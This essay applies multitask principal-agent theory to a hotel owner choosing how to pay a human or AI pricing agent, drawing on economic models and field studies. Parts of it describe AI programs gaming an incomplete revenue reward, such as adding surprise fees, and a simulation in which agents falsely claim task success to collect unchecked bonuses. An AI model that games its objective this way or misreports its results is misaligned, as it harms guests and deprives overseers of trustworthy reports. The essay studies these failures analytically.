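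Revenue partly reflects goodwill. A program that learned from several years of bookings could in principle detect that guests who paid a surprise fee tend not to come back. But the lost revenue shows up months after the fee, mixed with the effects of weather and competition, and a program that scores each night separately would miss it.

These departures limit the damage without removing its cause. In the example with the $12 ceiling, the program still goes above the best fee, and the owner loses little only because her guests walk away soon afterwards. For a particular hotel, the theorem predicts the direction in which a revenue reward pushes the program, but not how far or how quickly the program will go.

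### A bad objective or a lack of skill

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already treated incomplete rewards as a multitask problem. They argue that a designer often thinks of a job as one task when it is several. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid harming people in the break room. Designers can reward a self-driving car for finishing a trip quickly without speeding or crashing, but they struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. The unreliable reward for cooperation may not have much effect unless they weaken the reward for speed.

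"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" acknowledges an apparent difference from employment. An employee has his own interests, whereas a designer sets the AI agent's goal, so the designer's and agent's goals should in principle match. But the agent pursues the reward as written. If that reward differs from what the designer intended, each side can do well by its own standard at the other's expense. The paper calls such an agent "weakly strategic", a label that requires only the ability to optimize, not hidden plans.

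Kolt, a legal scholar, is more doubtful about the economics in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He finds agency theory useful for describing the problems of AI agents, such as hidden information and uncertain loyalty, but considers its usual remedies a poor fit. Performance pay works through self-interest, which software arguably lacks. He quotes Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Programming an agent to care about its own money might be technically feasible, but it could create the conflict of interest that performance pay is supposed to solve.

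Kolt also objects that incentives address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. A customer-service agent may misstate company policy because the case is unfamiliar, and changing its reward won't necessarily teach it the policy.

The objection about money does little to weaken the multitask argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent is not paid and does not want money. It does damage because it maximizes an incomplete objective, and the remark Kolt quotes describes that behaviour.

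The point about competence is stronger, and an owner should consider it before she blames the reward. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a more capable agent would make the same mistake. If a program leaves half the rooms empty on the night of a concert, it has priced badly, and a more capable program would not. But a program that adds a $30 charge at the last step of the booking may be doing well on the measure it is rewarded for, and a more capable program might find the charge sooner. In Kolt's opening example, which is of this second kind, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Kolt asks what implicit limits apply, and the question becomes more urgent as agents become more capable.

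Human agents can also be incompetent. Kolt notes that Hendry made a similar observation about them in 2002, calling it "honest incompetence". A revenue manager can neglect the fee rule because his commission rewards other things or because he has misunderstood the rule.

Hanson (2019) and Carlier and Davidson (2020) disagreed earlier about how much agency theory can reveal about AI in general. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson responded to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue measurable proxies. Hanson read this as a claim about enormous agency failure, and argued that the economic literature gives little reason to expect such losses merely because agents become more capable than their principals. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, by Carlier and Davidson, replied that the literature's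 models rarely include such agents. It also found that the models' results depend heavily on particular assumptions, and noted that the models usually assume that agents work for pay.

Their caution also applies to pricing, though they were discussing much larger risks. If the agent is a program, an owner has good reason to distrust a commission rate calculated from the 1991 formula, because the formula depends on effort costs that the program doesn't have. The prediction that the agent will neglect a duty needs fewer assumptions: only that the objective leaves out the duty and that the agent has a choice that trades it for revenue.

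### A language model on a fixed wage

A language model has something like limited attention. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) describes a model as an agent that maximizes the reward implied by its prompt within a budget of computing effort. Effort used on one aspect of the output is unavailable for the others, like the hours of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remodeller. Limits on the model's abilities also link aspects. For example, some models may be unable to avoid inventing facts without getting worse at something else. The theory can therefore cover Kolt's concern about competence as well as the objective.

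In this framework, prompts can be too coarse to specify the output exactly. An instruction to raise revenue is too coarse because both careful forecasting and hidden fees raise revenue. If a unit of computing effort brings in twice as much revenue when used on fees than on forecasting, the model best follows the instruction by devoting its whole computing budget to fees. A larger budget would not correct this imbalance, because it increases output without widening the range of mixtures that prompts can obtain.

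However, the budget is an assumption. The experiments combine lists of references from several copies of a model and don't test whether models neglect unmeasured duties. Reading one fee description takes a model very little computing, and a model with computing power to spare could check every description without pricing less carefully. Scarce attention is therefore a weaker reason to expect neglect from a model than from a human manager.

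An owner can also leave revenue out of the instruction. She might ask the model to propose tomorrow's rates from last year's bookings, take equal care to describe fees accurately, and consult her before adding any charge. The model then has no number to raise at the expense of the fee descriptions, so it resembles the fixed-wage agent in Proposition 1, who follows the owner's preference.

The resemblance depends on the model following directions, and a model isn't indifferent in the way the theorem requires. Its training may have left it with habits, such as treating any hotel's pricing as a way to raise revenue. An owner who deletes the revenue target and gives no other directions lets those habits determine how the model divides its attention.

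An owner who uses software has one advantage over the homeowner in Proposition 1. To get more work from a person than he would volunteer, the homeowner needs to offer a reward that may distort his attention, but the owner can give a language model more computing time without rewarding it for revenue.

The analogy doesn't extend to the reinforcement-learning program. If every price earns the same reward, the program has nothing to learn from. It also can't follow written instructions, so removing revenue from its objective helps only if the designer replaces it with something else.

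### Promising a program a bonus

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, examined whether an owner could motivate a language model by promising it a bonus, first in a simulation and then with real models. In each run, the simulated agent works through 3,000 varied tasks, chooses how much effort to give each one, and reports whether it succeeded. Under one arrangement, it works from a fixed prompt with no bonus. Under another, it earns half of a task's value whenever it claims success, and nobody checks the claim.

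The unverified bonus did not change delivered value. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent actually succeeded on 54.4% of tasks without the bonus and 54.7% with it, and the rate of false claims was 0.333 in both cases. The principal's net value, counting bonuses as cash, fell from 5,269 to −3,166. Su concludes that such bonuses are transfers to the agent and not incentives.

This result follows largely from the simulator's design. In its equations, a bonus increases effort only in proportion to the strength of verification, and the chance that the agent attempts a false claim doesn't depend on the bonus. The equal rates of false claims are therefore no evidence of how a language model would respond to money. Su acknowledges that the agent's response is a modelling choice. The setting also differs from a revenue commission, since the hotel can verify revenue from its till. A closer match would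 be a vendor that charges for the extra revenue it claims to have produced, with no independent check.

In the experiment with real models, Su gave two language models 60 checkable office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents, under four arrangements, for a total of 240 runs. Half the runs included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With a small model and one attempt per task, the message changed the success rate from 90% to 86.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). The real models made almost none of the false claims that dominated the simulation.

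Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a longer thinking budget, and allowing one retry after a failure, raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% without the bonus message. This supports Kolt's view that many failures are failures of competence, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the stronger model from that of the retry. The evidence is also thin, because the models already succeeded on every task in the other three groups, leaving only 15 scheduling tasks where they could improve.

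The bonus message offered a reward for success at a task that Su had already defined and could check, so it didn't change what the models had to do. An instruction to maximize revenue does change what counts as success, and none of the 60 tasks included a second duty that a model could sacrifice to follow such an instruction.

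## Judging revenue as a measure of what the owner wants

A contractor on commission and a program that maximizes booking income will both do whatever raises revenue. How much this harms the owner depends on which actions raise revenue and whether she wants them. She can work out much of this on paper before hiring anyone.

The owner begins with her list of duties and writes under each one the actions the agent could take, including actions she would never ask for. For each action, she then asks how doing a little more of it would affect this month's revenue, and how it would affect everything she cares about over several years.

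| Action | This month's revenue | Owner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand for a concert night | Rises | Rises |
| Answering complaints about rates | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Adding a charge at the last step of a booking | Rises | Falls |
| Selling rooms for less than they cost to service | Rises | Falls |
| Multiplying rates during an evacuation | Rises | Falls |
| Agreeing on rates with a competing hotel | Rises | Falls |

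A revenue reward encourages forecasting, which the owner wants, and gives the agent no reason to answer complaints. It also encourages the last four actions, all of which harm her. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for such actions in their general model, where the agent can affect a performance measure through activities the principal doesn't want, such as manipulating accounts.

### Revenue against profit

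Even an owner who cares only about money has reason to distrust revenue as a measure, because it leaves out costs. Suppose the hotel sells 100 − P rooms a night at a price of P dollars, and each occupied room costs $20 in cleaning, laundry and breakfast.

| Price | Rooms sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 70 | $2,100 | $700 |
| $40 | 60 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
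| $60 | 40 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| $70 | 30 | $2,100 | $1,500 |

An agent paid a share of revenue charges $50, while the owner would prefer $60. Cutting the price from $60 to $50 fills ten more rooms, but it raises revenue by only $100 and servicing costs by $200.

If the agent finds every price equally easy to set, a smaller commission doesn't change his choice, just as a smaller reward doesn't change a program's. To change the price he chooses, the owner has to change the measure. If she deducts $20 for each occupied room before calculating the commission, the agent's pay, like her profit, is highest at a price of $60.

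In this example, using revenue leaves her profit only $100 a night below the maximum. If the hotel had been charging $30, an agent on a revenue commission would still more than double its profit. But the gap grows quickly with the cost of a room. At $60 a room, the most profitable price is $80, which earns $400 a night. Revenue is still highest at $50, where the hotel loses $500 a night.

### Noise, distortion and past correlation

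An owner might try to skip this exercise if her records show that revenue and profit have always moved together, because paying for revenue then seems safe.

Suppose the owner charged $60 a room every night last year, while demand rose and fell with the weather and the events calendar. Each occupied room left $40 after costs, so profit was exactly two-thirds of revenue every night, and the two were perfectly correlated. She then hires an agent on a revenue commission. He cuts the price to $50, and on an average night revenue goes up and profit goes down. She could not have foreseen this from her records, because they covered no night on which anyone had cut the price to raise revenue.

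The same can happen with goodwill. A sunny summer may bring both more revenue and more returning guests, but that doesn't show what effect a new resort fee would have. Prendergast (1999) uses the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try to hit one even when the situation doesn't call for it. Among players who are trying to win games, the good ones may well hit more home runs, but it doesn't follow that a bonus for home runs would help a team win.

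Noise and distortion are separate faults in a measure. Noise, such as the effect of a flood or a trade fair next door, tends to average out over many months. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise revenue and the actions that raise the owner's true value. It doesn't average out, because the agent keeps choosing the same wrong actions. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterizes performance measures by these two properties, calling the problem that noise causes "risk". He treats many difficulties in designing real contracts as trade-offs between distortion and risk.

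Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, includes luck in both the measure and the principal's payoff. Only the luck in the measure affects the best commission, because it makes the agent's pay uncertain. Luck that raises revenue and profit together can produce a strong correlation between them in the accounts without making revenue a better basis for pay.

### A model with several actions

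The formula for α in the 1991 model assumed that revenue responds to pricing work alone. To include actions such as adding fees, we need a model in which several actions affect the measure. Baker published an early version in 1992, and Feltham and Xie developed the idea in 1994. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out a simple form of such a model.

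The agent chooses how much of each action to take, and a is the list of these amounts. The list f gives what one unit of each action adds to the owner's value, and the list g gives what it adds to revenue. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The owner's value is f·a, and the measure is g·a + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². The agent's cost is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared amounts. He receives a fixed fee plus b for each unit of the measure.

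He increases each action until one more unit costs him as much as it earns, so a = bg. The list f has dropped out. The mix of actions comes entirely from g, and the owner controls only the scale. The joint surplus is

b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g) − ½rσ²b²

where r is again the agent's dislike of risk. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best reward strength:

b = f·g / (g·g + rσ²)

At that strength the surplus is ½(f·g)² / (g·g + rσ²).

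Suppose the hotel's agent can forecast demand, add fees and handle complaints, with invented values f = (3, −1, 2), g = (3, 2, 0) and rσ² = 1. A unit of work on fees raises revenue by 2 but lowers the owner's value by 1, while a unit of work on complaints raises her value by 2 and doesn't affect revenue. Then f·g = 9 − 2 = 7 and g·g = 9 + 4 = 13, so the best b is 7/(13 + 1) = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Forecasting | Added fees | Complaint handling | Joint surplus |
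|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on revenue, b = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Commission on revenue, b = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly aligned, noiseless measure, b = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 |

The −1 in the last row means that the agent removes charges the hotel already has. At b = 1 on revenue, he does the right amount of forecasting, but the arrangement creates no net value. His work is worth 7 to the owner, which equals his effort cost of 6.5 plus the risk premium of 0.5.

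The agent ignores complaints at any b, because he does no unpaid work in this model. The best b is well below 1 mainly because of the fees. If a commission also drew him away from unpaid work, as in the 1991 model, the owner would have another reason to keep the commission low.

Budde splits the surplus into three factors, so the owner can see whether noise or distortion is the larger problem. The first is the best possible surplus, here 7. The second measures alignment, (f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)), which is 1 when f and g point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the hotel it is 49/182, or about 0.27. The third measures precision, g·g / (g·g + rσ²), and is about 0.93. Multiplying the three gives a surplus of 1.75.

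Distortion therefore costs the hotel about 5.12 and noise only about 0.13. Perfect revenue records, or an agent indifferent to risk, would raise the best b only from 0.50 to 0.54. The owner could gain far more from a better-aligned measure, even a very noisy one. A perfectly aligned measure would need 42 times the variance of revenue to be as poor a basis for pay. The hotel's profit over several years might be close to perfectly aligned, if the agent stays that long.

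### Who takes the actions

If the agent had a single duty, the owner could rank measures by their signal-to-noise ratio. Thiele shows that this ranking also works with several duties if all the measures lead the agent to divide his effort the same way. Otherwise, the owner also has to know how burdensome each action is for the particular agent.

Suppose adding fees takes the agent four times as much effort as before, perhaps because the booking platform makes new charges awkward to set up. The best b rises to 0.77 and the surplus to 3.28. If instead the agent is a vendor whose system adds fees with a quarter of the original effort, the best b falls to 0.04 and the surplus to 0.02, so revenue becomes almost useless as a measure. The lists f and g are the same in both cases. So an owner who got good results by paying an employee on revenue can't assume she will get them by paying a vendor the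 same way.

Budde even constructs a case in which the principal should choose the distorted measure. Only one of the agent's two actions is valuable to her. One measure counts only that action, while the distorted measure counts both equally. The two measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Because doing one action makes the other easier, the agent does some of both under either measure. He responds more readily to the distorted measure, so the principal can get effort from him while exposing him to less risk. If he is sufficiently risk-averse (r above 2 in the example), this benefit outweighs the distortion. Budde concludes that how well the agent's actions align with what the principal wants matters more than how well the measure does.

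The value of b has no such meaning for a program with no effort costs. The lists are still useful, because the program will, if it can, take an action that raises revenue even when that action lowers the owner's value.

### Changing the measure or adding another

The owner can make revenue a better measure by excluding parts of it. If guests reclaim half of the added fees, deducting refunds changes g to (3, 1, 0). If she pays commission only on room income, g becomes (3, 0, 0).

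She can also add a second measure, such as a score for the agent that rises as complaints fall. Each unit of added fees lowers this score by 1 and each unit of complaint handling raises it by 2, so its list is (0, −1, 2). Let rσ² again be 1. Thiele's formula for the best weights on several measures together gives the following results for the hotel.

| What the agent's pay depends on | Best weights | Joint surplus |
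|---|---|---|
| All revenue | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two independent counts of all revenue | 0.26 each | 1.81 |
| Revenue after refunds | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| Room income without fees | 0.90 | 4.05 |
| All revenue, and complaints | 0.65 and 1.05 | 4.90 |
| Room income without fees, and complaints | 0.90 and 0.83 | 6.13 |

A second count of revenue adds very little because it only reduces noise. The complaints score adds 3.15 because it rewards complaint handling, which revenue doesn't measure, and penalizes the fees that a commission on revenue encourages. It also raises the worthwhile commission on revenue from 0.50 to 0.65, since the agent now has a reason to hold back on fees. Excluding fee income gives most of the same benefit and may require no new data.

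If the owner has as many independent measures as the agent has duties, she could in principle weight them so that the agent divides his effort ideally. Thiele finds that she usually does better to accept some distortion, because those weights can also expose the agent to a great deal of risk.

### When an addition is not worth having

Complaint numbers are noisy. In the model, extra noise reduces the benefit of the complaints score but never makes it negative, provided the owner lowers the score's weight to match. If the score's rσ² is 10 instead of 1, the surplus from all revenue plus complaints falls from 4.90 to 2.97. At 100 it is 1.92, hardly better than revenue alone. Collecting and checking complaints also takes work. If that work reduces the surplus by 0.5, the score is worth having only if its rσ² is below about 31.

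A wrong weight does more damage. If an owner believes that rσ² is 1 when it is really 10, and so keeps the weights 0.65 and 1.05, her surplus is −0.06, which is lower than if she had ignored complaints.

Agents can also manipulate the score, for instance by hiding the complaint form. Suppose each unit of effort spent hiding it improves the score by 3. If this only wasted the agent's time, it would have the same effect as raising rσ² from 1 to 10, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that manipulation can act like noise. But hiding the form also deprives the owner of useful information and annoys her guests. If that costs her 1 per unit of effort, the best weight on complaints falls from 1.05 to 0.20, and the surplus is 2.06. Keeping the old weights would give a surplus of −3.21. If each unit of effort improved the score by 6, the best weight on complaints would be zero.

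Refunds have a similar weakness. An agent whose commission falls with every refund can protect it by refusing refunds, which leaves guests angrier than before. The owner should therefore add the ways to manipulate each new measure to her table of actions and consider how they would affect her true value.

### Subjective evaluation

The owner will still want some things that no usable number measures. She may recognize that a fee description is accurate but misleading, or that an agent handled the week of an evacuation decently. She can take such things into account by promising a bonus that depends on her own judgement of the year's work.

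Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat an example from the economic literature that shows why such judgement is useful. A garage that pays its mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. The owner can easily count completed repairs, but it is harder to measure how honest the diagnoses are. An experienced owner could form an opinion about their honesty by looking over some of the cars, much as a hotel owner could judge a pricing agent by making a few bookings herself.

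A bonus of this kind is an implicit contract, a promise that no court can enforce because nobody can verify the judgement behind it. The owner can therefore call good work poor and keep the money. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) examine when such a promise is credible. Its credibility depends on what the owner would lose if she broke it and the agent stopped believing her.

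Suppose the hotel owner's judgement works as well as the complaints score did. If she breaks her promise, she has to go back to paying on measured income alone. This costs her 3.15 in every later period if the alternative is a commission on all revenue, but only 2.08 if it is a commission on room income without fees, so she has less reason to keep her promise with the second commission. Baker and colleagues show that if the objective measures are close enough to perfect, the alternative is so attractive that no implicit contract is feasible.

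Better objective measures can also have the opposite effect by making the continuing relationship more valuable. The principal then has more to lose by cheating, so she can put more weight on her own judgement. An owner therefore can't assume that better booking data will make her own evaluation unnecessary.

She can also combine the two by deciding at the end of the year how much each number should count. This lets her disregard revenue that came from a trade fair or from charges she dislikes. The agent can't tune his work to a formula he hasn't seen, but he faces more uncertainty about his pay, so he may ask for a higher fixed fee.

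Her judgement has the weaknesses of any other measure. It is noisy if she looks at only a few bookings, and distorted if the agent can impress her with polished reports instead of better work. If she looks only at the monthly revenue figure, her subjective bonus is in effect a revenue commission.

Some learning algorithms use something like subjective evaluation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention methods in which a person judges a subset of an agent's actions, and the system uses those judgements to predict the reward for the rest. The owner of a pricing program could rate a sample of its prices and fee displays in this way. She owes the program no bonus, so she can't break a promise to pay one. But the program would then maximize predicted ratings, and she would have to consider which unwanted actions could raise them, as she did with revenue.

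## Setting the strength of pay for people and firms that price for the owner

Once the owner has chosen a measure, she has to decide how much of the agent's pay should depend on it. She can use the 1991 formula only if she knows how much goodwill work a commission would displace, and she can't look that number up for her hotel. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how people in lending, sales and assembly jobs respond when their pay is tied more or less closely to a measure.

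### Loan officers paid by volume

A loan officer deciding on a small-business loan relies partly on hard information, such as a credit score, which anyone can check later, and partly on soft information, such as how convincingly the applicant explains the business in an interview. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large U.S. bank that had long paid its officers a fixed salary to screen applications. In 2005 the bank moved about half of the officers in its New England division to pay that depended on volume, hoping that they would find new borrowers.

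Officers in this pilot kept 80% of their salary and could earn a bonus on top. Dollars lent counted for half of the bonus formula, and the number of loans and the speed of the decision counted for a quarter each. To protect quality, the bank withheld the bonus if a later review judged more than 5% of an officer's approvals unsatisfactory. A branch committee also had to approve each loan. The committee included the branch manager, whose own pay depended on how well the branch's credit decisions turned out.

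The number of loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%. But the officers attracted hardly any new applications, and the applications they received were no better than before. The officers approved more of them and often lent more than the applicant had asked for. About 17% of the loans in the pilot exceeded the requested amount, compared with 3.5% among salaried officers. Within a year, 5.2% of the pilot loans fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 4.2% of the loans made by salaried officers.

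The approved loans looked as sound on paper as ever. Credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in the pilot officers' decisions, while the weight of their own risk ratings fell by two-thirds, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. The bonus rewarded lending, and the officers neglected their own judgement of what the scores left out. The review and the committee may have failed to stop this because a reviewer sees mostly hard information in the file.

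Forecasts based on the old pay also became unreliable under the new pay. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a model of defaults to the bank's 2004 loans. It still predicted defaults on loans made by officers on salary in 2005, but not on loans made by officers in the pilot, mainly because it failed on loans larger than the borrower had requested. A hotel owner could be misled in the same way if she judges an agent on commission by benchmarks from years of fixed pay.

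The bank assigned officers according to which of two computer systems, left over from a merger, held their records. This wasn't random, although the two groups looked alike in 2004. The bank also changed the officers' job when it changed their pay, so the study can't isolate the effect of the bonus. A year of default rates doesn't show whether the extra loans lost money, since most of the borrowers were paying interest on larger sums. Before that was known, the bank's managers put everyone back on a fixed salary, after their risk division warned them early in 2006 that defaults were higher than expected.

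### Commissions that accelerate

A badly designed commission can harm even the outcome it measures. Enterprise software salespeople often earn accelerating commissions, whose rate rises with the quarter's sales. The blog post *REPOST* (2013) gives typical rates of 2% on sales of $100,000, 5% on $500,000, 8% on $1 million, and up to 25% on $8 million.

Suppose the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, and a saleswoman has two customers, each ready to buy $500,000 of software. If she closes one deal in each quarter, she earns $25,000 twice. If she closes both in the same quarter, she earns 8% of $1 million, or $80,000. Moving one signature by a few weeks earns her an extra $30,000. The easiest way to get the customer to change the date is to offer a discount, and the vendor bears nearly all of the cost.

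Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found this behaviour at a leading software vendor. Its salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and Larkin estimates that the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue. The vendor measured the sales they brought in, and they neglected the duty of holding out for a good price. The estimate covers one vendor and doesn't show how much its sales force would have sold under weaker incentives.

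The problem here is the shape of the scheme more than its average strength, since a constant rate would give the saleswoman no reason to change the timing of a deal. A hotel owner creates the same problem if she pays an agent 2% of revenue up to a yearly target and 10% beyond it. In December, an agent just short of the target has a reason to sell next spring's rooms cheaply if the bookings count towards this year.

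Targets cause trouble even when the pay rate above them is modest. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reported that sales at one Fortune 500 company rose by $1 million a month after it removed its quotas. Targets can also bias the people who administer them. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a quota of their own. Of the cases in which these managers kept weak salespeople or adjusted those salespeople's targets, it attributes 13–15% to the managers' own quotas. So if the hotel's general manager has a revenue target, the owner should be wary of letting him judge the pricing agent's performance.

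### A secret inspection in five factories

Researchers can seldom measure a duty that the employer can't see. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did so in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by hiring inspectors without the workers' knowledge. The 126 workers in their experiment did simple jobs, such as packing alarm devices or fitting parts into clocks, at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it, and they didn't record who had made a faulty item. The hired inspectors checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

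After a round of ordinary work, each worker spent one round with a bonus and another with only a letter of encouragement. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which was about 24% above average output. It was generous, at roughly 40% of base pay.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were rare, though: on average, workers under the bonus made about 1.6% of all the mistakes they could have made, compared with 1.2% with the letter. Output still rose after Hong and colleagues subtracted the defects. For a factory that throws away a faulty clock, the bonus might well be worth paying. But a hotel owner could lose years of a guest's business over a misdescribed fee, so the same increase in errors might not be worth it to her.

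The bonus affected workers very differently depending on how the factory already paid them. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, output rose by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7%, and the defect rate did not change significantly. The journal version of the paper (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage.

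Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates were already close to their limit. Their model produces this pattern if each increase in speed is harder than the last. The invented cost function for the hotel doesn't have this property, so equal steps in α move equal amounts of attention. If the factory pattern holds for pricing, the first step away from a fixed fee displaces the most goodwill work. The lack of a further loss among the workers on piece rates isn't evidence that piece rates are harmless, because in the model they had already given up some quality before the bonus arrived.

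The comparison between the two kinds of factory is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because Hong and colleagues randomized the order in which workers got the bonus but not their base pay, which each factory had chosen to suit its main products. Each session lasted about three days, and the workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off opportunity. An agent who expects to keep a client for years might take more care.

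A letter of encouragement is worth considering because it raised output by about 9% by itself. Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in the defect rate when they compared workers with themselves. Almost all of the gain came from workers on a fixed wage. The letter may have worked because it made people feel noticed. The experiment shows only that the effect lasted through a working day, so an owner can't count on the effect of one letter lasting all summer.

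### Jobs in which quality held up

Many studies of performance pay have found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues review several of them and argue that employers could often see the unrewarded work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List paid a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

A study of academic referees by Chetty, Saez and Sandor shows the difference within a single job. When an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know, became slightly shorter.

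Other employers make the worker bear the cost of bad work, as in Lazear's study of windscreen fitters who had to redo faulty jobs at their own expense. In experiments with teachers in Kenya and India, performance pay improved the results it rewarded without harming the others, perhaps because the duties were not substitutes or because the teachers had time to spare. These results are evidence against assuming that every commission does harm.

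Some of the reassuring results are less useful than they seem, because a bonus that doesn't change behavior can't displace unrewarded work but isn't worth paying either. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, for example, found that performance pay in American health plans had no noticeable effect on rewarded or unrewarded care.

The hotel owner may find it much easier to monitor an unmeasured duty than to pay for it. A contract needs a number that both sides accept, but an agent may take more care over fees simply because he expects her to look at them. She could tell him that she will make a test booking every month and go through the charges with him. The bank's experience shows that such checks have limits. Test bookings would reveal a misleading fee, but not that the agent had stopped thinking about why regular guests were drifting away.

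### Doctors who moved to weaker pay

If strong pay draws people away from unmeasured duties, weaker pay should let them return. Quebec had long paid most specialist doctors a fee for each clinical service, so they earned nothing for teaching and administration. In 1999 the government offered a mixed contract that paid C$300 for each half-day of work, plus fees that averaged 41% of the old ones.

*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) compared 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who did not. The switch reduced the doctors' volume of billable services by 6.15% and raised the average time they spent on each by 3.58%. It also raised their hours of teaching and administration by 7.9%, or about 40 minutes a week on an earlier average of 8.3 hours. This increase is relative to the other doctors, because in the raw averages both groups cut back on this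 work and those who switched cut back less.

The fees fell by more than half, but the measured work fell by only about a sixteenth. This offers some reassurance to an owner who fears that an agent will stop working as soon as his commission shrinks. But the weaker incentives came with higher pay. Average income rose from about C$179,000 to C$201,000 among the doctors who switched and hardly changed among the others.

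The doctors also chose the contract themselves, since a hospital department adopted it only if its vote was unanimous. Those who switched had provided fewer services than the others even before the change. Dumont and colleagues dealt with lasting differences between doctors by comparing each doctor with his or her own earlier record. The estimates still apply only to doctors who wanted the new contract, and an agent forced to accept a smaller commission might respond differently.

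The doctors reported their own hours, and the time per service includes time between patients, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of care. The data also do not show whether patients recovered better. The half-day payment covered teaching and administration directly, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra teaching came from the lower fees and how much from being paid to teach. An owner who copies the arrangement should do both, for example by reducing the revenue share and paying the agent for a set number of hours on fee checks and complaints.

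### How oil companies choose

Petrol stations offer evidence on which contracts firms choose when they face this problem. A dealer often runs a second business on the same site, and the oil company has to decide how strongly to reward him for selling petrol, which is the measured task. *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice* (Slade, 1996) used contracts from Vancouver to examine how the features of the second business affected that reward.

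Slade's model predicts stronger rewards for petrol where the second activity is less complementary with it. "Complementary" has a different meaning here than in the 1991 model, where complementary duties justify a higher commission. Slade's measure covers how the price of one product affects demand for the other, whether luck in the two businesses moves together, and how easily the dealer can shift effort between them. If effort shifts easily, the duties are substitutes in the 1991 model's sense, and that model also recommends weaker rewards. Shared luck matters because a dealer who relies on both businesses can't offset a bad month in one with a good month in the other.

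These contracts show what the oil companies decided but not how the dealers spent their time, so an owner can't use them to estimate how much work a stronger reward would displace. They also can't show that the companies chose well.

Shepard (1992), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price and Asset Characteristics*, studied gas stations in eastern Massachusetts. The results are consistent with oil companies using strong incentives where the dealer's unobservable effort is important, and direct control where observable effort is. A hotel owner might pay an agent a share of room income to encourage careful forecasting of demand, since nobody can see that care but revenue partly reflects it. She might set the charges on the booking page herself, since anyone can see them.

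An owner who hires an outside firm should expect it to ask for more commission than an employee would get. Lafontaine and Slade (2013) survey research on sales forces and franchising in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting* and call this difference a strong regularity. They also find that most firms use a small set of standard contracts, often just two, and don't adjust the terms to each location. A pricing supplier's standard terms may therefore have little to do with what a particular hotel owner would lose if the supplier neglected her guests.

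### What a pricing supplier can charge for

A supplier of pricing software or AI agents can charge a flat subscription, a share of revenue, a share of the measured increase in revenue (uplift), or a price for each result. These forms can produce the same bill in an ordinary year but give the supplier very different incentives.

Suppose a hotel takes 10,000 bookings a year at an average of $200, earning $2 million. The owner and the software supplier agree on a baseline of $1.88 million, their estimate of what the hotel would have earned without the software, so the uplift is $120,000. The owner would then pay $24,000 under any of four contracts: a flat fee of that amount, 1.2% of revenue, 20% of the uplift, or $2.40 per booking. The table shows how much the supplier's income would change under each contract if the year had gone differently.

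| Event | Flat fee | 1.2% of revenue | 20% of uplift | $2.40 per booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts bring 250 more bookings and $50,000 | $0 | +$600 | +$10,000 | +$600 |
| A surprise charge of $4 per booking brings $40,000 | $0 | +$480 | +$8,000 | $0 |
| Lower rates bring 500 more bookings but lose $50,000 | $0 | −$600 | −$10,000 | +$1,200 |
| A trade fair next door brings 500 more bookings and $100,000 | $0 | +$1,200 | +$20,000 | +$1,200 |

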